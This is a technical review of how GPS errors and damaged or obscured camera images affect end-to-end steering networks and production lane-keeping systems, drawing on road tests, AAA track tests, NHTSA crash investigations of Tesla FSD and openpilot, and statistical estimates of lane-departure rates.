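In *Variational End-to-End Navigation and Localization* (2018), Amini, Rosman and colleagues gave a steering network a picture of the surrounding roads in place of a target point. Software draws the picture from OpenStreetMap, a free public map, and crops it to the area around the car's estimated position. A second picture marks the route in red. The network combines both pictures with images from three cameras and outputs a steering curvature.

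Without the marked route, the network outputs a range of possible curvatures as a mixture of up to three bell curves. One bell curve is enough on a plain stretch of road. At a fork or junction, the network outputs one for each way the car could go, and when the marked route is available, it is used to choose among them.

A GPS error shifts the map image, and the network has no built-in tolerance for this shift. Image networks often respond similarly wherever an object appears in an image, but Amini and colleagues deliberately limited this property for the map by using fewer layers, because the car's place on the map carries information. The camera images can still correct the result if the network has learned to rely on them when they conflict with the map. For example, if the map puts a junction 10 m too close, the camera images show that the road hasn't opened up yet.

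The same network can also run in reverse, to check the position. For each position the car might be in, the software works out which steering the network would consider likely there, given the camera image. Positions where the map and the image agree gain probability:

$$P(x \mid I, M) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[\frac{P(s \mid x, I, M)}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,P(s \mid x', I, M)}\right] P(x)$$

Here *x* is a candidate position and heading, *I* the image, *M* the map and *s* a steering command. The average in the denominator is over all candidates *x′*. Suppose two candidates start with equal probability, and a certain steering command is four times as likely at the first as at the second. The relative likelihoods are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. Given that command alone, the first candidate's probability rises to 4/2.5 × 0.5 = 80% and the second's falls to 20%. The software averages the resulting probabilities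 over many commands.

The method relies on bends and junctions, so it is probably better at finding the car's position along a road than within a lane. On a long straight road, the image looks much the same at every candidate position. The coarse OpenStreetMap road lines used here also have no lane markings to compare with the image.

Amini and colleagues trained their steering network on only 25 km of suburban driving. It then drove a Toyota Prius along a test track of about 1 km with nine intersections, none of them in the training data. The car had a high-grade combined GPS and inertial unit, and the researchers did not add position errors to the steering test. The test therefore shows that a network can steer with a coarse map, but not how large a position error it tolerates.

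### Noise, bias, jumps and outages

A controller's response to a position fault depends on how it uses the position. The table compares a target point with movement calculated from successive positions, for readings taken half a second apart.

| Fault | Target point | Movement between readings |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 2 m | Scatters by 2 m around the right place | Wrong by about 2.8 m every time |
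| Constant bias of 3 m | 3 m off for as long as the bias lasts | Correct |
| Jump of 20 m | 20 m off until the position recovers | Wrong by 20 m once, then correct |
| Frozen position | Stays in the same place relative to the car | Zero |

A network that uses only the movement would hardly react to a 3 m bias, while one that follows the target point could leave its lane. If the position and heading freeze on a straight road, a target point 5 m ahead stays 5 m ahead, and the car never receives the signal to turn. If they freeze in a bend, the point stays off to one side, and the car keeps receiving a signal to turn after the bend has ended.

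Fang et al. and Shon et al. added only zero-mean noise to the position. No experiment described here had a learned controller drive with a constant position bias, a GPS jump or a GPS outage.

Some experiments come close to reproducing a GPS fault. Yeon and colleagues fetched stored street views from 500 m away, which is equivalent to a constant position error, but they used recorded drives. Removing the map from D2HDMap imitates one effect of a GPS outage, but the network doesn't steer. Bench2Drive's target points jump by tens of metres, as they would after a GPS jump, but each new point is actually on the route ahead.

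In simulation, modular systems that accepted false positions have driven out of their lanes. An end-to-end controller can use the camera image to stay in its lane. The most useful remaining measurement is how well this works when the position has a steady bias, since bias, unlike noise, doesn't average out.

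## Tests on real vehicles

Tests on real cars include effects that recordings and simulators partly leave out, such as steering delays and the camera's response to real sunlight. They are slow and risky, so most use short routes and few runs. They have focused on damaged images, bad weather and darkness rather than false GPS positions.

### Damaged images on a public street

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) drove a full-size Volkswagen Passat along a public street while software corrupted the live camera images. The street is 450 m long, with three bends, a 30 km/h limit and no lane markings, and parked cars partly block the right-hand side.

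The car kept a fixed speed of 20 km/h. Its controller closely resembles DAVE-2 and was trained on about 292,000 images from 150 human drives along the same street, plus mirrored copies. The paper does not describe shifted views like those NVIDIA used to teach DAVE-2 to return to the lane centre, so this network may have been worse at recovering from mistakes.

The researchers used 41 kinds of image damage, each at five levels. The levels follow *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, which increased each kind of damage until its researchers could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that point as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. A person can therefore still make out the street at level 5. Each kind of damage has its own scale, so level 3 glare and level 3 blur are not equally severe in any physical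 sense.

The software had to damage each image within 33 ms, before the network used it. Five kinds of damage, including rain and fog, took too long to apply, which left 36 to test on the car. For each kind, the researchers started at level 5 and worked down until the car completed the route. They seem to have made one run per level.

On the street, 15 of the 36 kinds of image perturbation caused a failure at level 5, whereas every kind caused failures in the simulator tests of *Benchmarking Image Perturbations*. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the street failures into five types. The counts below come from their published results.

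| Failure type | What the car did | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic start | The steering swung so strongly from frame to frame that the run could not begin | 12 |
| Understeer | Turned too little in a bend and drifted outward | 5 |
| Oversteer | Turned too sharply and left its intended path | 12 |
| Out of road | Drifted off a straight stretch as small errors added up | 0 |
| Collision | Touched a fixed obstacle such as a parked car | 7 |

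The 17 runs with understeer or oversteer are the closest to lane departures in the usual sense. Some of the collisions also began with the car turning too little in a bend. It started to recover but still drifted into the parked cars beyond the bend.

The car completed the route with synthetic sun glare at level 2, but glare at levels 3, 4 and 5 caused understeer about halfway along. Darkening the image caused understeer only at level 5, in a single run, so chance may have played a part. Brightening it caused no failure at any level.

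Motion blur, defocus and random noise caused no failures either, even at level 5. In Ceccarelli and Secci's simulations, however, blur and noise were among the worst faults. Weaker damage in the street tests may explain the difference, since a person can still understand the scene even at the highest level. The networks and their training also differed.

The failures clustered in five places, three of them in the middle of the route. As in Ceccarelli and Secci's simulations, bends caused many of the failures.

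Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested a modular system on the same car. It followed a mapped route, detected obstacles with laser scanners, and took its position from a GPS and inertial unit accurate to about 2 cm. When they damaged the laser data, most failures were collisions, with a few cases of understeer and one departure from the road. The car could still locate the road from the map and its accurate position, so it mainly lost track of the parked cars. The researchers did not disturb the position data, so they did not test whether the car could stay on the road when its position was wrong.

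### Predicting road failures from recorded images

Before driving, the researchers applied the same damage to 3,840 images from a two-minute recording of the street and measured how much each kind of damage changed the network's steering. The next table gives the typical change in steering-wheel angle, in degrees, calculated from the published mean squared errors over all five levels.

| Damage | Typical steering change on recordings | Levels at which the car failed |
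|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 93° | 2 to 5 |
| False colours | 76° | 3 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 65° | 3 to 5 |
| Frost | 60° | 2 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 51° | None |
| Black patches | 44° | 4 and 5 |
| Darkening | 43° | 5 |
| JPEG compression | 34° | 3 to 5 |
| Blur as through frosted glass | 27° | 3 to 5 |
| Pixelation | 18° | 5 |
| Motion blur | 15° | None |

The recorded error had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the street. A value of 1 would mean that both measures put the cases in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. None of the five combinations of damage and level with the largest recorded errors were among the five that ranked worst on the street.

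That lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because each combination was run only once. Each failure rate is therefore either 0 or 100%, so all the failed combinations tie for worst, and any choice of five among them is partly arbitrary. The kinds of damage that were most harmful on the recordings also caused failures on the road. Six of the kinds tested on the car had a mean squared error above 1 (a typical change of more than 57 degrees), and all six caused failures at three or more levels. Nine of the other 30 kinds also caused failures.

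A large recorded error was therefore a reliable warning in this study, but a small one did not show that the car was safe, partly because the measure ignores direction. Steering errors that alternate between left and right can score the same as a steady error to one side, even though the steady error takes the car off the road much sooner.

The car could complete a run and still follow its path poorly. Of the completed runs, the one with images blurred as if through frosted glass had the highest average cross-track error, 1.29 m, with fairly smooth steering. The published results include no run with clean images on this part of the street. On the full street, the same network averaged 1.18 m with clean images, so the blur may have added little error.

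### Retraining on damaged images

Lambertenghi and colleagues then made one damaged copy of each training image, with a random kind and level of damage, and retrained the network on the originals and copies without changing its design. Each copy kept the same correct steering as its original, so the network could learn to find the street in a poor image.

The researchers compared the two networks on the full 450 m street in four real conditions: low sun, mud on the windscreen, raindrops on the windscreen, and a wet road. Each network drove three times in each condition, and they alternated between the two so that both had similar light and traffic.

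| Condition | Original network, runs failed | How it failed | Retrained network, runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 3 of 3 | Three collisions | 0 of 3 |
| Mud | 3 of 3 | Two oversteer, one collision | 0 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 3 of 3 | One collision, two oversteer | 0 of 3 |
| Wet road | 2 of 3 | One out of road, one collision | 0 of 3 |

The original network failed 11 of its 12 runs in difficult conditions, while the retrained network completed all 12. Two of the original network's glare runs ended after 13% and 14% of the route, or roughly 60 m and 11 seconds of driving.

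If retraining had made no difference, the chance of all 11 failures occurring with the original network would be about one in 200,000. This calculation assumes that the runs were independent. They were not quite independent, because they were repeated drives past the same parked cars, but the difference is too large for this to explain.

The result is less informative about how safe the retrained network is. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 12 runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>12</sup>. The highest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies

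$$(1-p)^{12} = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

At 95% confidence, the retrained network could therefore still fail in up to about 22% of runs under this mix of conditions. For any single condition, with only three successful runs, the failure rate could be as high as 63%. The 12 runs total only 5.4 km, so the network could still fail as often as once every 1.8 km on average. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 consecutive runs without a failure, or just under seven hours of driving on this street.

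Real conditions caused different failures from synthetic ones. With synthetic raindrops at level 5, the original network completed its shorter route, but with real drops on the windscreen it failed all three runs, after covering 35% to 61% of the full street. Synthetic glare caused understeer, while real glare led to collisions. Tests with synthetic damage alone would have missed this controller's failures with raindrops.

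Retraining helped even though the imitations of damage were inaccurate. For example, the retrained network completed all three wet runs, although none of the 41 kinds of damage imitates a wet road. Training on many kinds of damage may have made it rely on features that remain visible in most conditions, such as the overall shape of the street. With clean images, its average cross-track error was 1.02 m, compared with 1.18 m for the original network, but three runs each are too few to establish an improvement.

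The retrained network had twice as many training images and possibly more training time, which could explain some of its advantage. A third network, retrained for just as long on undamaged copies, would show how much of the gain came from training on damaged images.

Smooth steering was not a sign of safety in these trials, since a controller that barely responds to the image can steer smoothly even toward an obstacle. In mud, the original network changed its steering less from frame to frame than the retrained one did, yet it failed every run.

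The trials covered one car on one street, and both networks had trained on that street. Lambertenghi and colleagues reduced the risk of memorisation by training in autumn and testing in winter, and the parked cars changed from day to day. But the bends and buildings stayed the same, so a network could have learned where to turn from a few landmarks. Retraining on damaged images might help less on a street outside the network's training data.

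At 20 km/h, a car also has more time to correct a mistake than at normal traffic speeds. The street had no junctions, and the 41 kinds of damage did not include a frozen or completely black image. Because the controller had no GPS input, the tests do not show whether training with false positions would protect a network that uses a target point.

### Camera and lidar images on rural roads

An older comparison covered longer distances on harder roads. In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2023) at the University of Tartu trained networks to steer a Lexus along narrow gravel roads in Estonia that also serve as rally stages. Some networks received images from an ordinary front camera, while others received lidar images with separate channels for distance, the strength of the returning laser light and ambient infrared light. Both types had the same design,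 close to DAVE-2's.

The training data came from about 460 km of daylight driving between May and October. The researchers tested each network on a 4.3 km section in both directions, about 8.4 km in total, at 80% of a human driver's speed. They counted an intervention whenever the safety driver had to turn the wheel to avoid danger, except at junctions or for oncoming traffic. A careful driver takes over before the car leaves the road, so an intervention does not always mean a lane departure.

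| Condition | Input | Interventions in each run | Average distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, day | Camera | 2, 4 and 7 | 1.9 km |
| Autumn, day | Lidar | 2, 2 and 3 | 3.6 km |
| Autumn, night | Camera | Left the road immediately | – |
| Autumn, night | Lidar | 8 and 3 | 1.5 km |
| Winter, snow | Camera | Left the road immediately | – |
| Winter, snow | Lidar | 19, 22 and 34 | 0.3 km |

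By day, camera and lidar gave similar results. The camera networks needed 13 interventions in total and the lidar networks seven, but the tests took place in different seasons, and Tampuu and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly. Results also varied a lot between repeated runs. One lidar network needed eight interventions on its first night run and three on its second.

The lidar networks could still drive at night because a lidar supplies its own light. The camera networks failed, but they had only dipped headlights and had not been trained on night driving, so this does not show that cameras are useless after dark. Neither type had been trained on snow. In snow, the lidar networks drove reasonably well among trees but often failed between open fields, where there was little beside the road for the laser to measure.

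In the camera tests at night and in snow, a missing software setting also swapped the red and blue channels of the live images, so the networks received colours they had never trained on. The autumn daytime tests had the same fault, so the team discarded those camera results and repeated the daytime test in spring, but it did not repeat the tests at night or in snow. The researchers expect that correct colours would have made little difference, because the camera networks could still drive with the swapped colours in other tests. However, in the tests on the Passat, false colours at level 3 or above ended in collisions.

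A second mistake involved the lidar, which someone had moved to a different place on the car before the spring session. The lidar networks drove worse than expected even after the team adjusted the images. Both mistakes are realistic examples of sensor faults because the images arrived on time and looked plausible but no longer matched the training data.

The Estonian tests also show a weakness of average cross-track error. In snow, the lidar networks drove an average of 0.24 to 0.28 m from the human driver's path, compared with 0.22 to 0.25 m on an autumn day, but they needed roughly ten times as many interventions. The average hardly changed because the safety driver kept bringing the car back before it could stray far. A count of interventions or lane departures is therefore more informative than an average distance whenever a human can take over.

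Errors on recorded drives predicted driving performance better in Tampuu and colleagues' tests than in the German team's street tests. Over 17 test drives, the average steering error on recordings had a correlation of −0.76 with the distance per intervention, meaning that larger errors went with shorter distances. A measure of how jerky the steering was on recordings predicted the distance almost as well, with a correlation of −0.72. One likely reason for the difference between the studies is that Tampuu and colleagues used recordings from the same track and a similar season, with real weather in them, whereas the German team added synthetic damage to one cloudy drive. The two studies also used different kinds of correlation.

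The same project gives some indication of how much training on the test route helps. When the team added drives on the test section to the training data, the lidar network needed no interventions, compared with two or three before. The camera network needed three, no better than the others. This evidence is weak because the team trained only one network of each type this way, but it doesn't suggest that familiarity with the street alone explains the retrained Passat network's success.

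### Track tests of production lane keeping

Lane-keeping systems in ordinary cars have been on sale for years, and independent organisations can test them without access to the software. Many of these systems are not end-to-end, because they use a camera to find the lane markers and then calculate the steering from the markers' position. They can lose the markers in rain, but they may respond differently from a learned controller when that happens.

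*Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), by the American motoring organisation AAA, reports track tests of four 2020 models. A nozzle sprayed the windscreen with a litre of water a minute while the wipers ran at a medium setting. The road was dry and nearly straight, about 580 m long, with clear markers 3.7 m apart. The driver set the speed at 72 km/h and loosened their grip on the wheel. Each car made four runs without water and four with it.

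The car crossed a lane marker in 11 of the 16 wet runs, or 69%.

| Car | Behaviour with water on the windscreen |
|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | Swung from side to side farther and more often than when dry |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | Stayed farther left for the first half, then drove much as it did when dry |
| Toyota RAV4 | Left the lane in two of four runs |
| Volkswagen Tiguan | Left the lane in all four runs |

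In six runs, all with the Toyota or the Volkswagen, the car left the lane and the test ended early. In the other five, the car crossed a marker but seems to have continued to the end.

Some of these cars also had trouble in dry conditions. The RAV4 left the road in one of its four dry runs. MotorBiscuit's *AAA Says Rain Hampers Driving Assistance Tech*, a news article and a weaker source than the test report, gives an overall failure rate of 37% in ideal conditions, which would be six of 16 runs. If that is right, failures rose from six to 11 in the rain. With so few runs, an increase at least that large would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The Tiguan's failures in all four rain runs are stronger evidence that rain was the cause, because its dry runs were steady.

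The spray put water in front of the camera but did not reproduce wet asphalt, mist from other vehicles or poor light. AAA also avoided testing in low sun. Real rain could therefore impair the camera more than this test did, although the spray was heavy enough to represent what AAA calls significant rainfall.

AAA also stamped a pattern of dirt and insect remains on the glass around the cameras and found little effect on lane keeping. The Enclave and the RAV4 each left the lane once, but two departures in 16 runs are too few to distinguish from the dry results. AAA did not test denser dirt, and the mud that stopped the original Passat network may have covered more of the view. The production systems had probably been trained or tuned on far more varied images than the Passat network, which had driven only one street.

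More recent tests of production cars have looked at ordinary driving. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) used signals from the cars' internal data network to trace lane-keeping failures to perception, planning or control, which was possible because these stages are separate in the systems it examined. It also found that the cars often drifted towards the outside of bends, and that the drift grew in proportion to the curvature. If a car is already 30 cm too far out in a 3.5 m lane when a camera fault begins, it has only 50 cm left before it reaches the edge of the lane.

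AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) covers newer cars in heavy traffic. Its testers recorded 151 cases of inadequate lane centring, one every 18 km or 32 minutes on average, and the driver had to intervene in 110 of them. AAA was not testing sensor faults, and a poorly centred car has not necessarily left its lane, but the figures show how often drivers may need to correct the steering in ordinary use. Any estimate of how many lane departures camera faults cause on the road has to exclude those caused by these everyday errors.

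## Crash investigations and fleet records

Private cars with driver assistance cover more distance in a day than researchers have driven in all the road tests above, and in every kind of weather. If sensor faults often took cars out of their lanes, some of the resulting crashes should appear in crash records. US records do include crashes in glare, fog and dust, but where the regulator has published details, the car usually hit something in its own path. The records also lack most of the data needed to calculate a rate.

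### Tesla's FSD in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of poor visibility. The conditions included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's opening summary stated that one car had killed a pedestrian and that another crash had reportedly injured someone. The car that hit the pedestrian was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

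On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls this the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall. The upgrade does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, nine crashes, and six more recent incidents for review.

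Information about seven of the nine crashes came from mandatory crash reports or the media, and information about the other two came from Tesla. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relays a Reuters report, describes one fatal crash and two others with injuries. The regulator's table lists two "injury incidents" but only one injury and one death, so one of those incidents is probably the fatal crash.

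Tesla's answers during the preliminary phase revealed further crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA found that in each one, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A car can rear-end another while staying centered in its lane, so these crashes are evidence of missed obstacles, not lane departures.

Fog tends to hide vehicles before it hides the lane. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which about 5% of it remains. If visibility is 100 m, a lane line 10 m ahead keeps about 74% of its contrast, while a car 80 m ahead keeps only 9%. A controller could therefore hold its lane and still hit a stopped car. Glare, by contrast, can wash out both the line and the vehicle at once.

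The investigation covers every version of FSD. The fatal crash happened in November 2023 and may have involved an older version with more separately built stages than the single network Tesla now describes.

### How degradation detection works and how it failed

Degradation detection software checks whether the camera images are still good enough to use, and warns the driver or limits the system if they aren't. Tesla introduced its version when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. Without radar, the software has to assess the cameras largely from their own images.

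NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, names two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The letter requests the size of the training data and the decision thresholds for both, which suggests that both are trained classifiers. Such a classifier scores how degraded each scene looks and acts when the score passes a threshold.

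Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose visibility is poor for one hour in every 100, and the detector warns during 95% of that hour and 2% of the good hours. It then warns correctly for 57 minutes and falsely for about two hours, so about two thirds of the warning time is false. A higher threshold might reduce false alarms to 0.5% of the good hours, or about 30 minutes, but detect only 80% of the bad hour. Drivers would take the warnings more seriously, but the system would miss 12 minutes of poor visibility instead of three.

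NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes impaired real detections.

The letter also includes questions about the form of the warning. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking away from the screen can hear a chime but may not see a yellow message. The letter also distinguishes between alerts on the screen, alerts with sound, and alerts that the driver never receives.

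A correct warning can still come too late to prevent a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) enters a dust cloud with a stopped vehicle 150 m inside it, six seconds away. If the software takes two seconds to recognise the dust and another second to alert the driver, and the driver takes 1.8 seconds to react, the car has 30 m left. It needs 45 m to stop under hard braking at 7 m/s², so it hits the vehicle at about 50 km/h. If the alert had come as the car entered the cloud, the driver would have had 105 m in which to brake.

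In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the agency. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time, though the effect could have been an earlier warning rather than an avoided crash.

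NHTSA is concerned about the updated detector as well as the original. In March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the image degradation caused by glare. Working from rawer sensor data could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't restore detail in saturated pixels, and it does little about fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens.

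### What the regulator asked Tesla in July 2026

The July letter contains 24 numbered requests, with answers due by 12 August. Several would supply figures that are missing from the public record:

- miles driven each month since July 2024, separately for FSD, Autopilot, other assistance modes and manual driving
- the number of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms for each detector
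- the time between the last visibility alert and each crash
- the FSD version, speed, video and planned path in each crash

Tesla can request confidential treatment for its answers, so some of these figures may never become public. NHTSA asked for miles by driving mode and car model but not by visibility, so its request doesn't cover the foggy miles needed to calculate a crash rate for foggy roads.

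The agency also defined poor visibility narrowly, as conditions that the car cannot clear. According to a footnote, wipers may clear ordinary rain, and headlights and exposure control may compensate for darkness and for light shining into the camera, respectively. The count could therefore leave out crashes in rain or at night even if the camera contributed. AAA's wet-windscreen tests, which it ran with the wipers on, suggest that the definition could exclude relevant cases.

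NHTSA also asked for the messages, tests and reports behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted earlier. The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, but its letter doesn't describe the contents.

Tesla generally holds that drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle. The letter points to a weakness in that position, since the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that the system could no longer see properly or that they needed to step in. It also lists 15 examples of public claims by Tesla and Elon Musk, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate.

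### openpilot and vehicles stopped in the lane

Another investigation involves openpilot, comma's driver-assistance software. NHTSA opened it on 21 September 2026, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). It covers an estimated 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four of the five injured 11 others.

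The regulator says it is concerned that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". That wording doesn't mention glare, fog, a dirty lens or a departure from the lane. Comma's own website gives a simpler possible explanation, warning that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its adaptive cruise control, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026).

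In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two passengers in the Toyota's rear seats died. Infobae reports that the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a third-party modification of openpilot. Investigators therefore have to establish which software was active in each crash before they can attribute anything to comma's own network. Comma did not respond to requests for comment.

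The case also shows how little a crude crash rate means. TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma's self-driving kit after a string of crashes* gives a company figure of 402 million miles driven, so five crashes would be one every 80 million miles. But the five are only the crashes that reached the regulator, the mileage may cover other devices and periods, and comma's total may or may not include miles driven on modified software.

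### Departures from the correct side of the road

A separate investigation of FSD is more relevant to lane departure because it covers traffic violations such as running red lights and driving against the direction of traffic. NHTSA's opening summary lists 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. A car on the wrong side of the road has usually left its lane, but the network may have planned that path after misinterpreting a junction. The count combines these cases with red-light violations and doesn't identify which involved sensor faults.

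The share of incidents that were crashes differs by source. Of the 58 incidents, 44 came to the agency as complaints, and only three of those involved a crash. Of the 14 that came from mandatory reports and the media, 11 were crashes. All nine incidents in the visibility investigation were crashes, and none came from a complaint. If glare caused a Tesla to drift half a metre over the line and the driver steered it back, the event would not appear in the visibility count unless somebody reported it.

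In a presentation on test scenarios, NHTSA (2026) lists lane and road departures among three crash types selected for study in cars with driver-assistance systems, along with intersection crashes and running into the vehicle ahead. The test conditions include wet and dry roads, curves, and day and night. A camera may struggle in some of these conditions, but a crash on a wet road at night could equally result from poor grip or an inattentive driver.

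### What crash and disengagement records contain

Since June 2021, a federal order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Espeland (2026), at NHTSA, analysed 1,493 such crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, all involving cars designed to drive without constant supervision. Each car's automated system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Analysts classified each crash by type and recorded what the car was doing beforehand, such as turning or standing still. Espeland reports only descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims from them.

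Sorting crashes by type can show which cars left their lanes, but not why. A report that a car drifted right and hit a barrier would fit a false GPS position, glare, a worn lane line or an ordinary steering error by the network.

Companies that test automated cars on California's roads have reported disengagements to the state since the 2010s. A disengagement occurs when the system gives up control or the test driver takes over. The companies also report miles driven, so readers can calculate disengagements per mile, whereas crash records lack the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Each company briefly describes the causes in its own words, so one may write "localization error" where another writes "unwanted manoeuvre" for the same fault. The reports don't cover driver-assistance systems such as FSD.

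| Record | Sensor cause | Lane departure | Miles driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Only if the description gives it | Often clear from the crash type or description | No fleet total |
| FSD visibility investigation | Yes, for cameras | Only if it led to a crash | Requested from Tesla in July 2026 |
| California disengagement reports | In the company's own words | Only if the description gives it | Yes |

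If a company reports ten disengagements for localization errors in 100,000 miles, that is one every 10,000 miles, but its cars may have left their lanes more or less often. The software may have detected a doubtful position and handed control to the driver while the car was still in the middle of its lane. The figure also leaves out position errors that neither the software nor the driver noticed.

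A departure caused by GPS error is especially hard to recognise from outside the car. Fog and low sun appear in photographs and witness statements, but a 3 m position error leaves no trace at the scene. To identify one, an investigator needs the position the car was using, an independent record of where it was, and evidence that the steering followed the false position. The July letter to Tesla requests each crash's coordinates, video and planned path, which might reveal a path shifted away from the visible lane. It doesn't cover GPS error because the suspected defect concerns cameras.

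A GPS failure is unlikely to explain a crash involving openpilot, since comma's notes indicate that GPS no longer influences the steering. Tesla's network receives a route, so a GPS failure remains a possible explanation for a crash involving a Tesla.

### Three terms, and which of them are known

The rate at which sensor faults cause uncorrected lane departures is a product of three terms:

$$r = f \times p_d \times p_u$$

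Here *f* is the number of faults per mile, *p<sub>d</sub>* the chance that a fault would take the car out of its lane if nobody intervened, and *p<sub>u</sub>* the chance that neither the driver nor other software corrects it in time.

| Term | Camera faults | GPS faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per mile (*f*) | Unknown for most causes | Partly known, for particular receivers and roads |
| Chance of departure (*p<sub>d</sub>*) | Known roughly for a few systems and severe faults | Unknown for learned controllers |
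| Chance of no correction (*p<sub>u</sub>*) | Unknown | Unknown |

Regulators' records show that certain camera faults occur in cars on sale, but not how often. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a Ford recall for rear-view cameras that can freeze while the car is reversing. Five Ford Maverick owners had complained of frozen images after the software fix. The agency redacted the number of failures that Ford had reported. The frozen images appear on a screen for the driver and don't feed a steering network.

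The data on GPS failures are better, because Reid and colleagues measured errors and outages over 27,500 km. But how long an error lasts matters as much as its size. A receiver that is 4 m off for one continuous minute has the same share of bad readings as one that is 4 m off for 60 separate seconds, but it produces one long fault instead of 60 short ones.

The chance of lane departure depends heavily on the system and the fault. In AAA's tests, cars crossed a lane marker in 11 of 16 wet runs. Even if those runs were independent, that result is compatible with a true chance from about 41% to 89%, and some of the crossings might have happened with a dry windscreen too.

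The last term is the least certain because it depends on what the driver is doing. In the steering calculation, a car at 50 km/h with a 1-degree error reaches the line in 1.2 seconds, which is less than the 1.8-second reaction time that Rubaiyat and colleagues quote. An error of 0.1 degrees gives the driver 3.6 seconds, which is enough for someone attentive but perhaps not for someone reading a message.

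Low sun can dazzle both the camera and the driver, and fog hides the road from both. Mud on the camera may leave the driver's view clear, and a GPS error never affects that view. Drivers are therefore probably less likely to correct the car's errors in glare or fog than when the lens is blocked or the GPS position is wrong.

This makes it risky to multiply overall averages. Suppose two faults each occur once in 10,000 miles. The first would cause a departure half the time and goes uncorrected in 10% of those cases. The second would cause a departure 1% of the time and goes uncorrected in 1% of those cases. Calculating each fault's departures separately and adding them gives about five per million miles. Multiplying the combined fault rate by the two simple averages gives only 2.8, because the fault most likely to cause a departure is also the least likely to be corrected.

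So little is known that the possible range of uncorrected departure rates is enormous. If a fault occurs every 10,000 miles, with a 10% chance of causing a departure and a 1% chance that nobody corrects it, there would be one uncorrected departure every 10 million miles. If each of the three figures could be ten times higher or lower, the rate could be anywhere from one every 10,000 miles to one every 10 billion. That range is too wide to support a useful conclusion about safety, so it makes sense to count departures directly if the records allow it.

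### The distance a direct count requires

If departures occur independently at a rate *r*, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e<sup>−*rm*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles, that chance must be no more than 5% at exactly one per million:

$$e^{-rm} = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{3.0}{10^{-6}} = 3.0\ \text{million miles}$$

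Each departure along the way lengthens the test.

| Departures recorded | Miles needed to show fewer than one per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

A single car driving 12,000 miles a year would take 250 years to cover three million. Those miles also have to include the relevant conditions, because three million miles in clear weather would provide very little evidence about driving in fog.

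Large fleets accumulate miles quickly. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla says that its cars worldwide drive half a million miles every three and a half minutes. At that pace they cover three million miles in 21 minutes. The figure doesn't separate FSD from manual driving, but even if FSD drove only 1% of those miles, it would cover three million in about a day and a half. It is harder to determine how many departures happened in that time and which of them began with a sensor fault.

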